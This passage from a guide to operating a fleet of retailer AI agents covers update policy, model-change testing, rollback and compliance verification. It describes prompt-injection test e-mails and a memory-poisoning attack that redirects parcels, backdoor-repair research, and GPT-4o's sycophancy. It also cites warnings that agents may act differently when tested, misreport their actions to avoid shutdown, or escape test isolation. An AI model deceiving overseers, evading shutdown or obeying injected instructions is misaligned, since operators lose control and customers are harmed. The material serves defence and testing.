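An attacker can also keep a machine on an old version by hiding new releases from it. A signed statement of the current version that expires after, say, a day makes this detectable. If the machine can't get a fresh statement, something is wrong, and the retailer's fail-closed rule can apply. The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates, includes both protections.

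Downgrade protection blocks the retailer from returning to an earlier version even when it has a good reason to. To allow this, the security team signs an exception that names one earlier version and expires after a few days. The agent must not be able to issue this exception.

### A waiting period that urgent fixes skip

A simple defence against hostile updates is to wait before installing new releases. Amazon took about a week to replace the bad version of its agent, so a three-day wait would have been too short, seven days borderline, and ten days comfortable. Some tools can enforce the wait automatically. The package manager pnpm, for example, has one setting for the minimum age of a release and another for exceptions.

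Malicious releases can still be found when most users wait to update, because some people will always install new versions at once and security companies scan new packages without running them on anything important. Waiting protects best against attacks that somebody notices quickly, and does nothing against malicious code that goes unnoticed for a month.

A waiting period also delays fixes, including some that nobody has labelled as fixes. In the OpenClaw case, version 2026.1.29 appeared two or three days before the CVE record. A strict ten-day rule would have delayed it until 8 or 9 February, a week after the flaw became public. The rule should therefore lift automatically when an advisory lists the waiting version as the fix.

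Attackers may exploit this exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Before skipping the wait, the retailer should confirm that an independent database lists the flaw and have an engineer read the changes between the two versions. These checks take perhaps an hour for a small fix, but much longer if the release also includes thousands of lines of new features. That is a good reason to prefer suppliers that publish security fixes separately.

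### Automatic or operator-approved updates

People are often slow to install updates. The median time to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using is 43 days, so most organisations would do better with automatic updates. Requiring approval can add to the delay. If the only person who can approve an urgent fix is away for a weekend, 400 instances stay exposed for two more days. That adds 800 instance-days, three times the exposure of the retailer's whole enforced rollout.

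The argument for approving updates before they are installed is that they can change an agent's instructions as well as its code. Automatic updates also give whoever controls the supplier's release process direct access to every machine. This is a serious risk even with a payroll program, but when an agent holds keys to customer orders, the retailer's own security depends on the supplier's build system.

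The retailer can combine human approval with automatic updates by running an internal update server that holds approved versions. All 400 instances fetch their updates from it, so people approve each version once instead of updating each machine, and no instance contacts the outside publisher.

What needs approval can depend on the part:

- Library fixes that pass the tests can go out without a person, since they rarely change how the agent behaves.
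- A harness release needs one approval. For an urgent fix, a deputy can give it, and if neither person responds within four hours the update server makes the agents read-only.
- Public skills always need a reviewer, for the reasons that apply when the retailer first installs them.
- A hosted tool server may change without asking. If the hash of its tool descriptions changes, the retailer should suspend the connection until someone has read the new ones.

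Automatic updates are the better default for individuals and small firms, who have no update server and nobody to read release notes. The supplier can reduce the danger of automatic updates by sending each release to a small share of users first and letting people postpone it for a few days, but not indefinitely. In February, thousands of people were still running an unpatched version of OpenClaw, which was a much larger and more certain problem than a hostile update would have been.

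### When support ends

At some point a component's maintainers stop publishing fixes, and the routine above has nothing left to install. Even a component with no known flaws when support ends will probably turn out to have some, and nobody will fix them. The danger can last for years, since 55 of the 495 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data had been public for more than four years before the first known attack.

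The register should therefore list an end-of-support date for every part, and the part's owner should get a warning six months before it. EU law will eventually require manufacturers to support most products for at least five years, but many parts of an agent come from volunteers who don't commit to supporting them and often end projects without an announcement. The retailer needs its own test for these parts, such as treating one as unsupported after six months with no release and no reply to security reports.

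The retailer's best option is then usually to replace the part. This is easiest for skills, because a translation skill does one job and other skills do the same job. Replacing a harness may take months, and the retailer would have to test the whole agent again. It could instead pay someone to maintain the old code, perhaps sharing the cost with other users, but this rarely makes sense for a harness with hundreds of dependencies, as it does for a small library.

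If the retailer can't replace the part in time, it should isolate the part. An unsupported PDF reader could run in a sandbox with no network access and no keys, and pass on only the extracted text. An unsupported harness is much harder to isolate, because it needs access to the model, the e-mail and the orders to work. The retailer could make the harness read-only for, say, 30 days and then switch it off.

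When switching off an agent, staff should cancel its keys first, then remove the scheduled jobs that might start it again, and delete or archive its memory store, which contains customers' addresses. The instance stays in the register, marked as retired, so that the nightly comparison will flag it if it reappears on the network.

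## Testing a change of model, prompt or memory before release

An operator can learn how a new version of a model behaves only by running it. Engineers can't compare it with the old version line by line, as they can with a new version of a harness before installing it.

### Why a new model can break a protection

Some of an agent's protections are only instructions, which work only when the model follows them. Suppose the retailer's system prompt tells the agent to ask for the postcode on the order before changing an address. The current model skips this step once in 1,000 e-mails. A new, more accommodating model skips it once in 30, mostly when the customer sounds upset. The order server accepts those changes because it doesn't check the postcode itself.

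A new model may also use permitted tools to do something the rules were meant to prevent. If a deny rule blocks the tool that cancels orders, the old model might report that it can't cancel an order, while the new one might use the editing tool to set the quantity to zero. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and that systems can fail because of subtle incompatibilities between their parts.

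Other incompatibilities are obvious at once. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets "temperature", which controls randomness, to anything other than its default. A harness that sets a low temperature for consistency would stop working with these models. That is inconvenient but fairly safe, whereas the skipped postcode check is dangerous because every order still goes through.

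The retailer should move the postcode check into the order server, where no model can skip it. The retailer also needs to test whatever remains in the prompt.

### Changes that need a test

| Change | Who makes it | How the retailer finds out | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The retailer selects it | It planned the change | Before release |
| Unannounced change to a hosted model | The supplier | Its own tests, or complaints | Every night |
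| Edited system prompt | The retailer, the harness maintainers or the supplier | A changed hash, if it can see the text | Before release |
| Altered tool description | Whoever runs the tool server | A changed hash | Before reconnecting |
| Accumulated memory | The agent, as it works | Nothing marks the change | Every week |

Staff should run the same tests on a one-line edit to the system prompt as on a new model. For example, if a manager adds "be flexible with upset customers", the agent may start skipping the postcode check. Staff should keep every version of the prompt and record who changed it and why.

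The retailer should also store its prompts and tests in its own files. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's reusable prompts and evaluation platform, so customers who relied on them had to move their prompts and tests elsewhere.

An agent's memory changes continually rather than in releases. An agent that passed its tests in March with 500 saved notes may have 40,000 by June, and any of them can affect what it does. The weekly test should therefore use a copy of the current memory store, because a test with an empty one would miss problems caused by the notes.

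### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

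OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

Over the following two days, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full reversal took about 24 hours and ended roughly five days after the release began.

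Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the reversal and found changes that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence that the prompt caused the flattery, because OpenAI had edited the prompt in between to try to fix the problem.

The retailer should therefore test the exact combination of changes it plans to release, as well as each change separately. Before each release, someone should also read a sample of the agent's conversations and have the authority to stop the release if something seems wrong, even if every score is good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns.

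### Pin, follow the latest or run both

An operator can **pin** a dated model version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Test results then stay relevant for longer, and the operator can return to that version if a change fails. But a pinned model keeps its known weaknesses, and the supplier will eventually retire it. The supplier can also still change any filters or system messages it adds around the model.

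Following the latest version brings improvements without any work, including better resistance to prompt injection, but the agent can change on any day. For example, OpenAI's "chat-latest" name points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models instead for production. This approach suits a personal assistant with few permissions better than an agent that changes orders.

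**Running both** means sending copies of live e-mails to the new model while the old one continues to handle the originals. The new model's tool calls go to a test copy of the order server. With a 5% sample, the retailer would compare 1,000 address changes a day and pay for the extra model use. OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching.

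How long an operator can stay on a pinned version depends on the supplier.

| Supplier and type of model | Normal notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants such as chat or coding models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days |
| Microsoft, generally available | Retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead |

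OpenAI can use a faster schedule for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can shorten its notice if a model has compliance or security problems. Microsoft also restricts each model to existing customers starting 12 months after its launch.

Even the normal minimum notice isn't guaranteed. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. A user complained in the title of a thread on OpenAI's community forum that this was "without required notice". Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 30 September to 30 November 2026.

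The same model can also have different retirement dates on different services. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules, and OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a 30-day retirement period in ChatGPT that didn't apply to its API. The retailer's register should therefore record the date for the service the retailer uses. OpenAI publishes these dates in a form that a script can check. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model, so the retailer could find a forgotten instance that still calls an old version.

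The best arrangement for the retailer is to pin one version and start running its likely successor alongside it as soon as the supplier releases the new one. If the retailer waited for a 60-day retirement notice and then tested for two weeks, a failed test would leave about six weeks to rewrite the prompt or find another model. If it did nothing, requests to the retired model would fail and all 400 instances would stop at once.

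### What to test

The test needs four sets of cases:

- **Ordinary tasks.** These are several hundred anonymised customer e-mails with a known correct outcome, including long conversations and e-mails in different languages.
- **Forbidden actions.** The agent must refuse to issue a refund, change a stranger's order or skip the postcode check. The set should also include similar requests that it should accept, or a model that refused everything would pass.
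- **Known hostile inputs.** These are injections from the retailer's logs, its supplier and public collections. They show whether an attack that used to fail now works.
- **Fresh hostile inputs.** Someone writes new attacks against the new version and adjusts them after seeing its responses. The model's developer may have trained it on the known attacks, so passing those alone proves little.

A script should score each case from the test order server's records, because the agent's own report may be wrong. The hostile cases should run both with and without the injection filter. Otherwise, a filter that blocks every test attack could hide that the new model obeys far more of the attacks that reach it.

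The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Test e-mails should therefore look like real ones, with plausible names, order numbers and spelling mistakes. Running both models on live e-mail is also a useful check because nothing in those messages identifies them as a test.

### How many trials are enough

If the agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

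At 20,000 address changes a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 mistakes a day. Showing that a serious mistake happens less than once in 10,000 changes would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A fixed rule in the order server is usually a cheaper and more reliable way to guard against such mistakes than testing.

Comparing two versions takes more trials, because chance affects both results. The approximate number for each version is

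n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% level). The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size (80% power). For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives about 765 trials per version, in which we would expect roughly 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one.

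| Rise in failure rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | about 280 |
| 1% to 3% | about 765 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.5% to 1% | about 4,700 |

If each trial takes 30 seconds and 20 run at once, the 1,530 trials needed for both versions take less than 40 minutes. To catch unannounced changes, the retailer could run 55 trials every night. After two weeks it would have 770 trials, enough to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. A much larger rise would usually show up the next morning.

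If a team tests four sets at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 19% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^4). When a model fails one set, the team should repeat that test with new cases before rejecting the model.

The trials also have to be independent. Running one e-mail 300 times shows only how the agent handles that e-mail. The Trajectory Labs test described earlier ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 runs were independent, they would put a model's failure rate on such attacks below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the upper limit would rise to about 4%.

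### Why the limits don't hold against an attacker who adapts

These calculations assume that future inputs resemble the test cases. This is reasonable for ordinary e-mail from customers, who aren't trying to make the agent fail, but not for attacks, because an attacker looks for wording that the test missed.

If 1% of hostile e-mails of a certain kind succeed, an attacker who sends 300 different versions has a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^300). The attacker can then reuse a successful version, and it may work nearly every time, because the 1% was an average that included the wordings that fail.

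For fresh attacks, the retailer should measure how much effort an attack takes as well as the failure rate. It could give three testers two days each and count how many attempts they need for their first success against each version. If they typically need 200 attempts with the old model but 15 with the new one, the new model is easier to attack and the retailer should keep the old one. If all three testers fail, that is encouraging, but a more patient attacker might still succeed, so the order server's limits have to cover that possibility.

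### Small patches to a model's behaviour

Training a new model version can take months, so researchers have looked for smaller corrections. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to every prompt a prefix of 50 "virtual tokens", lists of numbers that take the place of words. The model's own parameters stay the same. The prefix is trained first to make the model imitate the answers of a safer reference model, and then to make it more likely to give those answers than its original ones.

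The patch for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, takes up 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model, and took 1.7 hours to train. The researchers tested it on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, generating 25 responses to each. The patch reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic response from 99.2% to 12.5%. Instructing the unpatched model to generate safe responses reduced it only to 83.1%. The patch was less effective on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, where it reduced the share from 98.3% to 45.8%.

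Other patches cut three models' compliance with 320 harmful requests from 68–70% to zero. That test didn't measure how often the patched models refused harmless requests, which matters a lot for a customer service agent. The toxicity patches barely changed the two Llama models' scores on a general knowledge test, but lowered Aya-23's from 49.4% to 44.0%.

The main weakness is that later patches can undo earlier ones. In a separate experiment with Llama-2-7B, 43% of prompts still produced toxic text after a toxicity patch. When Arif and colleagues trained the same patch to reduce gender bias as well, this rose to 58%, and when they added training on harmful requests, it rose to 85%. With an average of three separately trained patches, 99% of prompts produced toxic text.

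Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, address a different problem, the backdoor. An attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys them when a secret phrase is present. The method starts from a single reported failure:

1. It calculates how strongly each word fragment in the prompt affected the probability of the harmful response.
2. It divides the fragments into two groups by the strength of this effect and treats the stronger group as the secret phrase.
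3. It retrains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without the phrase, while penalising changes to its other behaviour.

The retraining used 300 clean examples. Across four tasks and five kinds of backdoor in a Llama model, the attacks succeeded 91–99% of the time before the repair and 0–5% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by at most five percentage points. Without the penalty for other changes, accuracy on one task fell to 49%. After another method in the comparison, called safety policy patching (a name Arif and colleagues also use for their method), at least 90% of attacks still succeeded in 17 of the 20 combinations of task and backdoor. A patch for general safety therefore shouldn't count as a repair for a backdoor.

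Gao and colleagues also tested backdoors built to evade their method, and only 1–2% of those attacks succeeded after the repair. But they designed these attacks themselves, and outsiders might find better ones. The hardest case had two triggers and needed a second round of repair. The researchers assumed that the reported prompt contained both triggers, but a real report might contain only one, and the repair would then leave the other in place.

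The retailer can't use either method on its hosted model. *Patcher* needs access to the model's parameters, and the prefix must be supplied as numbers, while hosted services normally accept text. An operator that runs an open model could use both, but should treat each patch as a new model version and repeat the tests for every earlier patch. ETSI recommends retesting only for major updates, and an operator might not consider a 4.71 MB file a major update.

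### Restoring a known-good state

When a change goes wrong, the retailer needs to restore the combination that last passed its tests. Restoring only one part can create a new combination that nobody has tested, such as the old model with a prompt written for the new one. The retailer should therefore save these together, under one label:

- the model's dated version and any patches to it
- the full system prompt
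- the harness, its libraries and the skills
- the tool servers' versions and descriptions
- permissions, rate limits and filter thresholds
- a snapshot of the memory store
- the test results and their date

The saved state should leave out keys and malware definitions. The identity team should issue new keys because someone may have stolen the old ones, and the malware scanner should keep its newest definitions because old ones would miss recent threats. The injection filter should also stay current unless it caused the problem. If it stays current, the team has to test it with the restored parts. If the old harness has a known security flaw, it needs another protection until the team patches it.

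Memory is the part operators are most likely to forget. Suppose the retailer installs a new model on Monday. On Tuesday, an attacker e-mails the agent and persuades it to save a note saying that parcels for a certain district now go to a collection point, which is really the attacker's address. On Friday, staff notice that parcels have been stolen, blame the new model and restore the old one. The note is still in the shared store, where all 400 instances can read it, and the old model may follow it just as the new one did.

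A full restoration has more steps:

1. Make all the agents read-only, including their access to memory.
2. Save a copy of the current memory for the investigation.
3. Find the earliest suspicious note and restore a snapshot from before it.
4. Restore the other saved parts and run the tests again.
5. Correct the damage outside the agent, such as changed addresses in the order database, which the snapshot doesn't cover.
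6. Return write access.

Restoring an old snapshot also deletes legitimate notes. If the agent saves 1,000 notes a day, going back four days removes about 4,000. The retailer can recover many of them if each note is stored with its save time and source e-mail. Staff can then scan those e-mails again and restore the notes that look safe. If they are unsure about a note, they should leave it out, because asking a customer again about evening delivery does much less harm than sending parcels to a thief.

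The retailer needs to keep snapshots for longer than it takes to notice a problem. If it keeps daily snapshots for only a week and discovers a hostile note three weeks after it was written, every snapshot will contain the note. Keeping daily snapshots for a month and monthly ones for a year would cover most cases, but the snapshots contain customers' personal data, so the retailer must protect them and delete them on schedule. A saved state that relies on a hosted model stops working when the supplier retires that model. Its label should include the retirement date, and the team needs a tested replacement before then.

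## Verifying that operators comply

A tested combination of model, software and memory protects only the agents that run it, so the retailer has to check what each agent is running. Outsiders sometimes need to know too. For example, a parcel carrier might offer to let the retailer's agents redirect parcels directly in its delivery system. Before issuing keys, the carrier wants to know that the retailer maintains its agents properly. It can't log in to the retailer's machines, so it has to rely on evidence from the retailer, a supplier or an assessor.

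### Which agents exist

If 380 of the retailer's 400 registered agents have current software and protections, compliance is 95%. If a search then finds 100 unregistered agents, the total rises to 500 and the share known to comply falls to 76%.

Some of the 100 may be up to date. If all of them were, the true figure would be 480 out of 500, or 96%, so it lies between 76% and 96%. The retailer should report 76% until someone has inspected the new ones. A registered agent that has stopped reporting should also count as non-compliant, because it could be broken or hijacked.

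Searching harder for agents can therefore lower the score, which gives a manager with a compliance target a reason not to search. The carrier should ask how the retailer searched, and the retailer should reward staff for finding unregistered agents.

Two separate records can give a rough idea of how many agents the search missed. Suppose the hosting platform lists 450 agents, the order server's log of keys shows 400, and 350 appear in both. Together the records contain 500 agents. If appearing in one record doesn't affect the chance of appearing in the other, the estimated total is

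N ≈ (450 × 400) / 350 ≈ 514

About 14 agents would then still be missing. The real number is probably higher, because an agent on an employee's laptop may well be absent from both records.

TheDATE of the count also matters. If 60 of 400 agents run an outdated filter for 20 days and are updated the night before an audit, the auditor will find 100% compliance. But outdated agents made up 1,200 of the 12,000 agent-days in that 30-day month, so average compliance was 90%. The carrier should ask for the monthly average as well as the latest figure.

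### What each agent runs

ETSI requires operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of a system's parts and how they connect, and to have tools that track the parts, authenticate them and control their versions. A retailer that claims to follow the standard should therefore be able to export a current record for every agent. The record should contain the harness version in memory, the hashes of the prompt and skills, the filter version, the date of the malware definitions and the key's permissions.

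Each entry should also include the time of the agent's last report. If a machine last confirmed its filter three weeks ago, the carrier doesn't know the filter's current state. The export should come straight from the systems that collect the data, because staff could alter unfavorable entries in a spreadsheet.

Permissions need a separate check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent can gain excessive access through misconfiguration or unintended role inheritance. Suppose the retailer puts its agents' accounts in the customer service group, and the finance team later gives that group the right to issue refunds. Every hash still matches and the register still lists "address changes only", but all 400 agents can now issue refunds. The nightly script should query the order server for the permissions each key actually has.

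For the hosted model, if the supplier returns a version name with each response, the harness can save it, but the name is still only the supplier's claim. The retailer's nightly tests of the agent's behaviour can reveal a large unannounced change, but they can't identify the model.

### Harmless tests of each protection

A record may show that a filter is installed and current even though the harness no longer sends any text through it. The only way to detect this is to send the harness test input that the filter should catch and check whether it does.

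Antivirus software has had such a test for decades. The EICAR file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, is a harmless line of 68 characters that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as a virus. An administrator saves it in a folder and checks whether an alarm follows. If it doesn't, the scanner is off, isn't checking that folder or can't send alerts. If it does, the scanner is working, but its definitions may still be years old, since even old ones include the EICAR file.

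Injection filters have no equally established test string, so the retailer would have to agree on **a marked harmless instruction** with its supplier. The filter would always flag a particular random phrase. The retailer then sends an e-mail from a test customer containing that phrase, followed by a request that any assistant reading it add the word "heron" to a test order. There are several possible results:

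- The filter withholds the e-mail and the security team receives an alert. The test has passed.
- The filter withholds the e-mail but no alert arrives. The filter works, but nobody would know about a real attack.
- The e-mail gets through and the agent ignores the request. The filter has failed, and the model happened to resist.
- The word "heron" appears in the test order. The filter has failed and the model obeyed a stranger.

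The retailer should repeat the test with the phrase in a PDF, a tool's output and a saved note, because a filter may check one type of input and miss another. It should also change the phrase now and then, because a prankster who learned it could add it to ordinary e-mails to get them blocked.

The marked phrase can't be used to measure how well the filter recognises real attacks. That requires the varied test cases described earlier. The marking would also make a test of the model unreliable, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

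**A blocked test address** checks the agent's isolation. The retailer sets up its own website, leaves it off the list of allowed hosts, and has a script try to reach it from inside the agent's environment. The connection should fail, and the website's log should stay empty. The script also has to reach an allowed host, because a broken network would make the first connection fail too. It should try every route, including shell commands, each tool server and any browser. It should also look up the website's name, because malicious code can leak data by putting it into the names it looks up.

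According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluation environments had let its models reach real organisations' systems. Although these were tests and not customer deployments, they show that operators must check that their agents are isolated instead of assuming it.

**A stop drill** checks whether staff can halt the agents. At a quiet hour, someone cancels the keys of several instances, or of the whole fleet, and measures how long the order server keeps accepting their changes. If the server checks for cancelled keys only every ten minutes, a hijacked fleet working at the limit of 3,000 changes an hour could make up to 500 more changes after its keys are cancelled. The drill also shows whether staff can find the list of unfinished tasks.

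The same approach works for the retailer's other protections.

| Protection | Harmless test | Passing result | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | Put the EICAR file in an incoming attachment | Quarantine and an alert | Daily |
| Injection filter | Send the marked phrase by each route | Text withheld and an alert | Daily |
| Network limits | Try a blocked address and an allowed one | Only the allowed one answers | Daily, and after any network change |
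| Permissions | Request a refund on a test order with an agent's own key | The order server refuses | Weekly, and after any change of roles |
| Fail-closed rule | Report a filter age of 25 hours for one test instance | The identity service issues a read-only key | Monthly |
| Remote stop | Cancel keys and time the last accepted change | All changes stop within the agreed time | Monthly for a few instances, quarterly for the fleet |

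Apart from the fleet-wide stop drill, scripts can run nearly all of these tests. Sending one marked e-mail a day to each of 400 instances adds 400 documents to the 100,000 that the filter processes daily. The tests should run at irregular times, so that nobody can switch a protection on just for the test. Staff must also exclude the test alarms from the filter's statistics, because including them would make the filter look much better than it is.

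### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The carrier could receive seven kinds of evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based on how easily each could be false, whether through error or dishonesty.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's statement | Who accepts responsibility | Nobody may have checked |
| Policy document | What staff are supposed to do | Staff may do something else |
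| Supplier's certificate | What an assessor examined, and when | It may cover an older version or different settings |
| Configuration records | Versions and settings on each machine | A compromised machine can send false ones |
| Independent logs | What the agent did in other systems | They can't show whether an unused protection works |
| Live test | That a protection worked on one route at one time | Other routes may be open |
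| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded | Approved software can still be faulty |

The order isn't absolute. Attestation is the hardest to forge, but a live test is better for finding out whether the filter blocks anything. Even a signed statement gives the carrier someone to hold responsible if it turns out to be false.

Independent logs, such as the order server's, can still be misleading. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate and staff may take longer to notice. They add that tools can act outside the monitored part of the system. If the e-mail server keeps no log, the retailer may have no record of a message that leaked 5,000 addresses, even if the order server logged every address change.

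The evidence the carrier needs depends on the access it grants. A signed statement and a recent export of the configuration records would probably be enough for read-only access to delivery times. For the right to redirect parcels, the carrier should also ask to see live tests and compare the retailer's logs with its own.

### Why an agent's report about itself is weak evidence

The retailer can't rely on its agents to report which version they are running or whether their filters are on, because the model can't inspect the machine it runs on. An agent would nearly always give a fluent answer, but the model produces that answer from its training and whatever is in the prompt. If the system prompt still contains last month's version number, the agent will probably repeat it.

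A model can report the settings more accurately if it has a tool for reading them, but it may skip the tool or misread the result. An attacker who has hijacked the agent through a malicious email can also dictate its answer.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown or a restriction, or hide flaws it has found instead of reporting them. The possibility that the retailer's agent could do this is enough to make its own reports unsuitable as proof.

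The agent's report is still worth comparing with the order server's log, because a mismatch gives staff something to investigate.

A script on the machine is more reliable than the model because it reads the files. But an intruder who controls the machine can replace the script with one that always reports the approved hashes, so the carrier needs evidence that the machine's software can't falsify.

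### Attestation step by step

Attestation starts with a security chip, or a protected part of the processor, that holds a private key. The key never leaves the hardware. The manufacturer supplies a certificate showing that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the harness. The chip adds each hash to a register, a small protected store. The new value is R′ = H(R ‖ h), where R is the old value, h is the new hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a program that starts later can't erase the record of an earlier one.
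2. **Challenge.** The verifier, which at the retailer would be the identity service, sends the machine a new random number.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the register values together with that number.
4. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the number. Because the number is new, a compromised machine can't reuse a signature from yesterday, when it was still healthy.
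5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the values with its list of approved software. If they match, it issues the agent's next hourly key.

A compromised machine could also forward the challenge to a healthy one and return that machine's answer. To prevent this, the identity service should encrypt the agent's new key so that only the chip that signed the answer can decrypt it.

The agencies would go further and have agents give a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The retailer could do this with little delay, since each instance changes about 50 addresses a day. Even if each proof took half a second, an instance would spend only 25 seconds a day on them.

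Keeping the approved list accurate takes more work. If the retailer uses three harness versions, four operating system versions and five firmware versions, a single register covering all three layers could have 60 legitimate values (3 × 4 × 5). With a separate register for each layer, the list needs only 12 entries (3 + 4 + 5). Staff must add the new values before each update, or 400 healthy agents will lose their keys.

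Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it behaves well. A machine with the vulnerable version of OpenClaw could have passed every step if that version was on the approved list. Software is also measured when it loads, so an attacker who exploits a flaw an hour later may leave the register unchanged. Attestation covers skills and system prompts only if the harness measures them too. The memory store changes throughout the day, so there is no approved hash to compare it with.

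Customers of hosted models often can't obtain attestation. The supplier would have to give them signed measurements from the machines that handle their requests, along with approved values to check the measurements against. Without these, a customer can attest its own harness but has to trust the supplier about the model.

Standards for data centres may eventually make compliance easier to verify. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes ETSI's specification TS 104 033. The specification includes logs protected from alteration or deletion, verifiable records of how a model was developed, and secure boot, which helps to ensure that nobody has altered a platform's components. But secure boot protects the platform locally, so a customer gets evidence only if the supplier passes on a signed measurement.

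### How many agents to check

The retailer can use scripts to read versions and hashes on every machine, so it has no reason to check only a sample. Sampling makes sense for work that needs a person, such as an assessor trying to get an injection past a sampled agent's protections.

The sample size is calculated the same way as for trials of a new model. If 5% of agents in a large fleet are non-compliant, a random sample of 59 has about a 4.9% chance (0.95^59) of containing none of them. A sample of 59 with no failures therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that under 5% of the fleet is non-compliant. The sample can be slightly smaller for a small fleet, because each check covers a larger share of the agents.

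| Claim at 95% confidence | Sample without failures, very large fleet | Sample without failures, fleet of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% non-compliant | 29 | 28 |
| Under 5% non-compliant | 59 | 55 |
| Under 1% non-compliant | 299 | 211 |

A non-compliance rate of "under 5%" may still be too high, since a fleet of 400 agents sharing one memory store could then include up to 19 non-compliant agents.

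If one agent in the sample fails, the assessor can no longer make the claim. An assessor who wants to allow for one failure should plan to sample 93 agents from the start. Starting with 59 and extending to 93 only after a failure gives two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence to about 93%.

The assessor should also draw the sample at random from all the agents found running. A sample drawn from the register of 400 would cover only registered agents and miss the 100 that the search found elsewhere. The assessor should not tell the retailer which 59 agents were chosen until the test begins, because staff could repair those first.

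Random sampling can miss a problem concentrated in a few agents. If ten agents in a separate office use an old network, a random sample of 59 agents from 400 has about a 20% chance of including none of them. The assessor should add at least one agent from every unusual configuration and keep those results out of the percentage.

### Outside assessors and who pays them

An outside assessor can look at things that the retailer wouldn't show to a customer. ETSI's European baseline standard requires operators to test a system before deployment, but only recommends that they use independent security testers with relevant skills. Operators that work with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should make sure that the provider follows the standard.

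The standard refers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing conformity. In its notice *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the British technology trade association techUK described that document as still in development. Wired-Gov carried the same text on 16 January 2026. If a supplier claims that an assessor has confirmed its conformity, the carrier should ask which document and version the assessor used.

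Rules for the assessors are also unfinished. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* describes a draft European standard for organisations that design and run certification schemes. The draft sets out procedures for assessing AI systems and links those procedures to the phases of a system's life cycle.

Companies can already buy certificates. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, the British standards body, launched schemes in October 2026 for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. A certificate for a model's performance would help the retailer choose a supplier, but it wouldn't show whether the retailer had patched its harness. AIUC-1, a private scheme written for AI agents, combines a yearly audit with technical tests at least every three months.

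Even quarterly tests are infrequent compared with how often an agent changes. With monthly updates, the retailer's harness will change about three times between tests, and the prompt and memory will change more often. A certificate can therefore describe an outdated version of the agent. The carrier should compare the versions on the certificate with those in the retailer's latest export.

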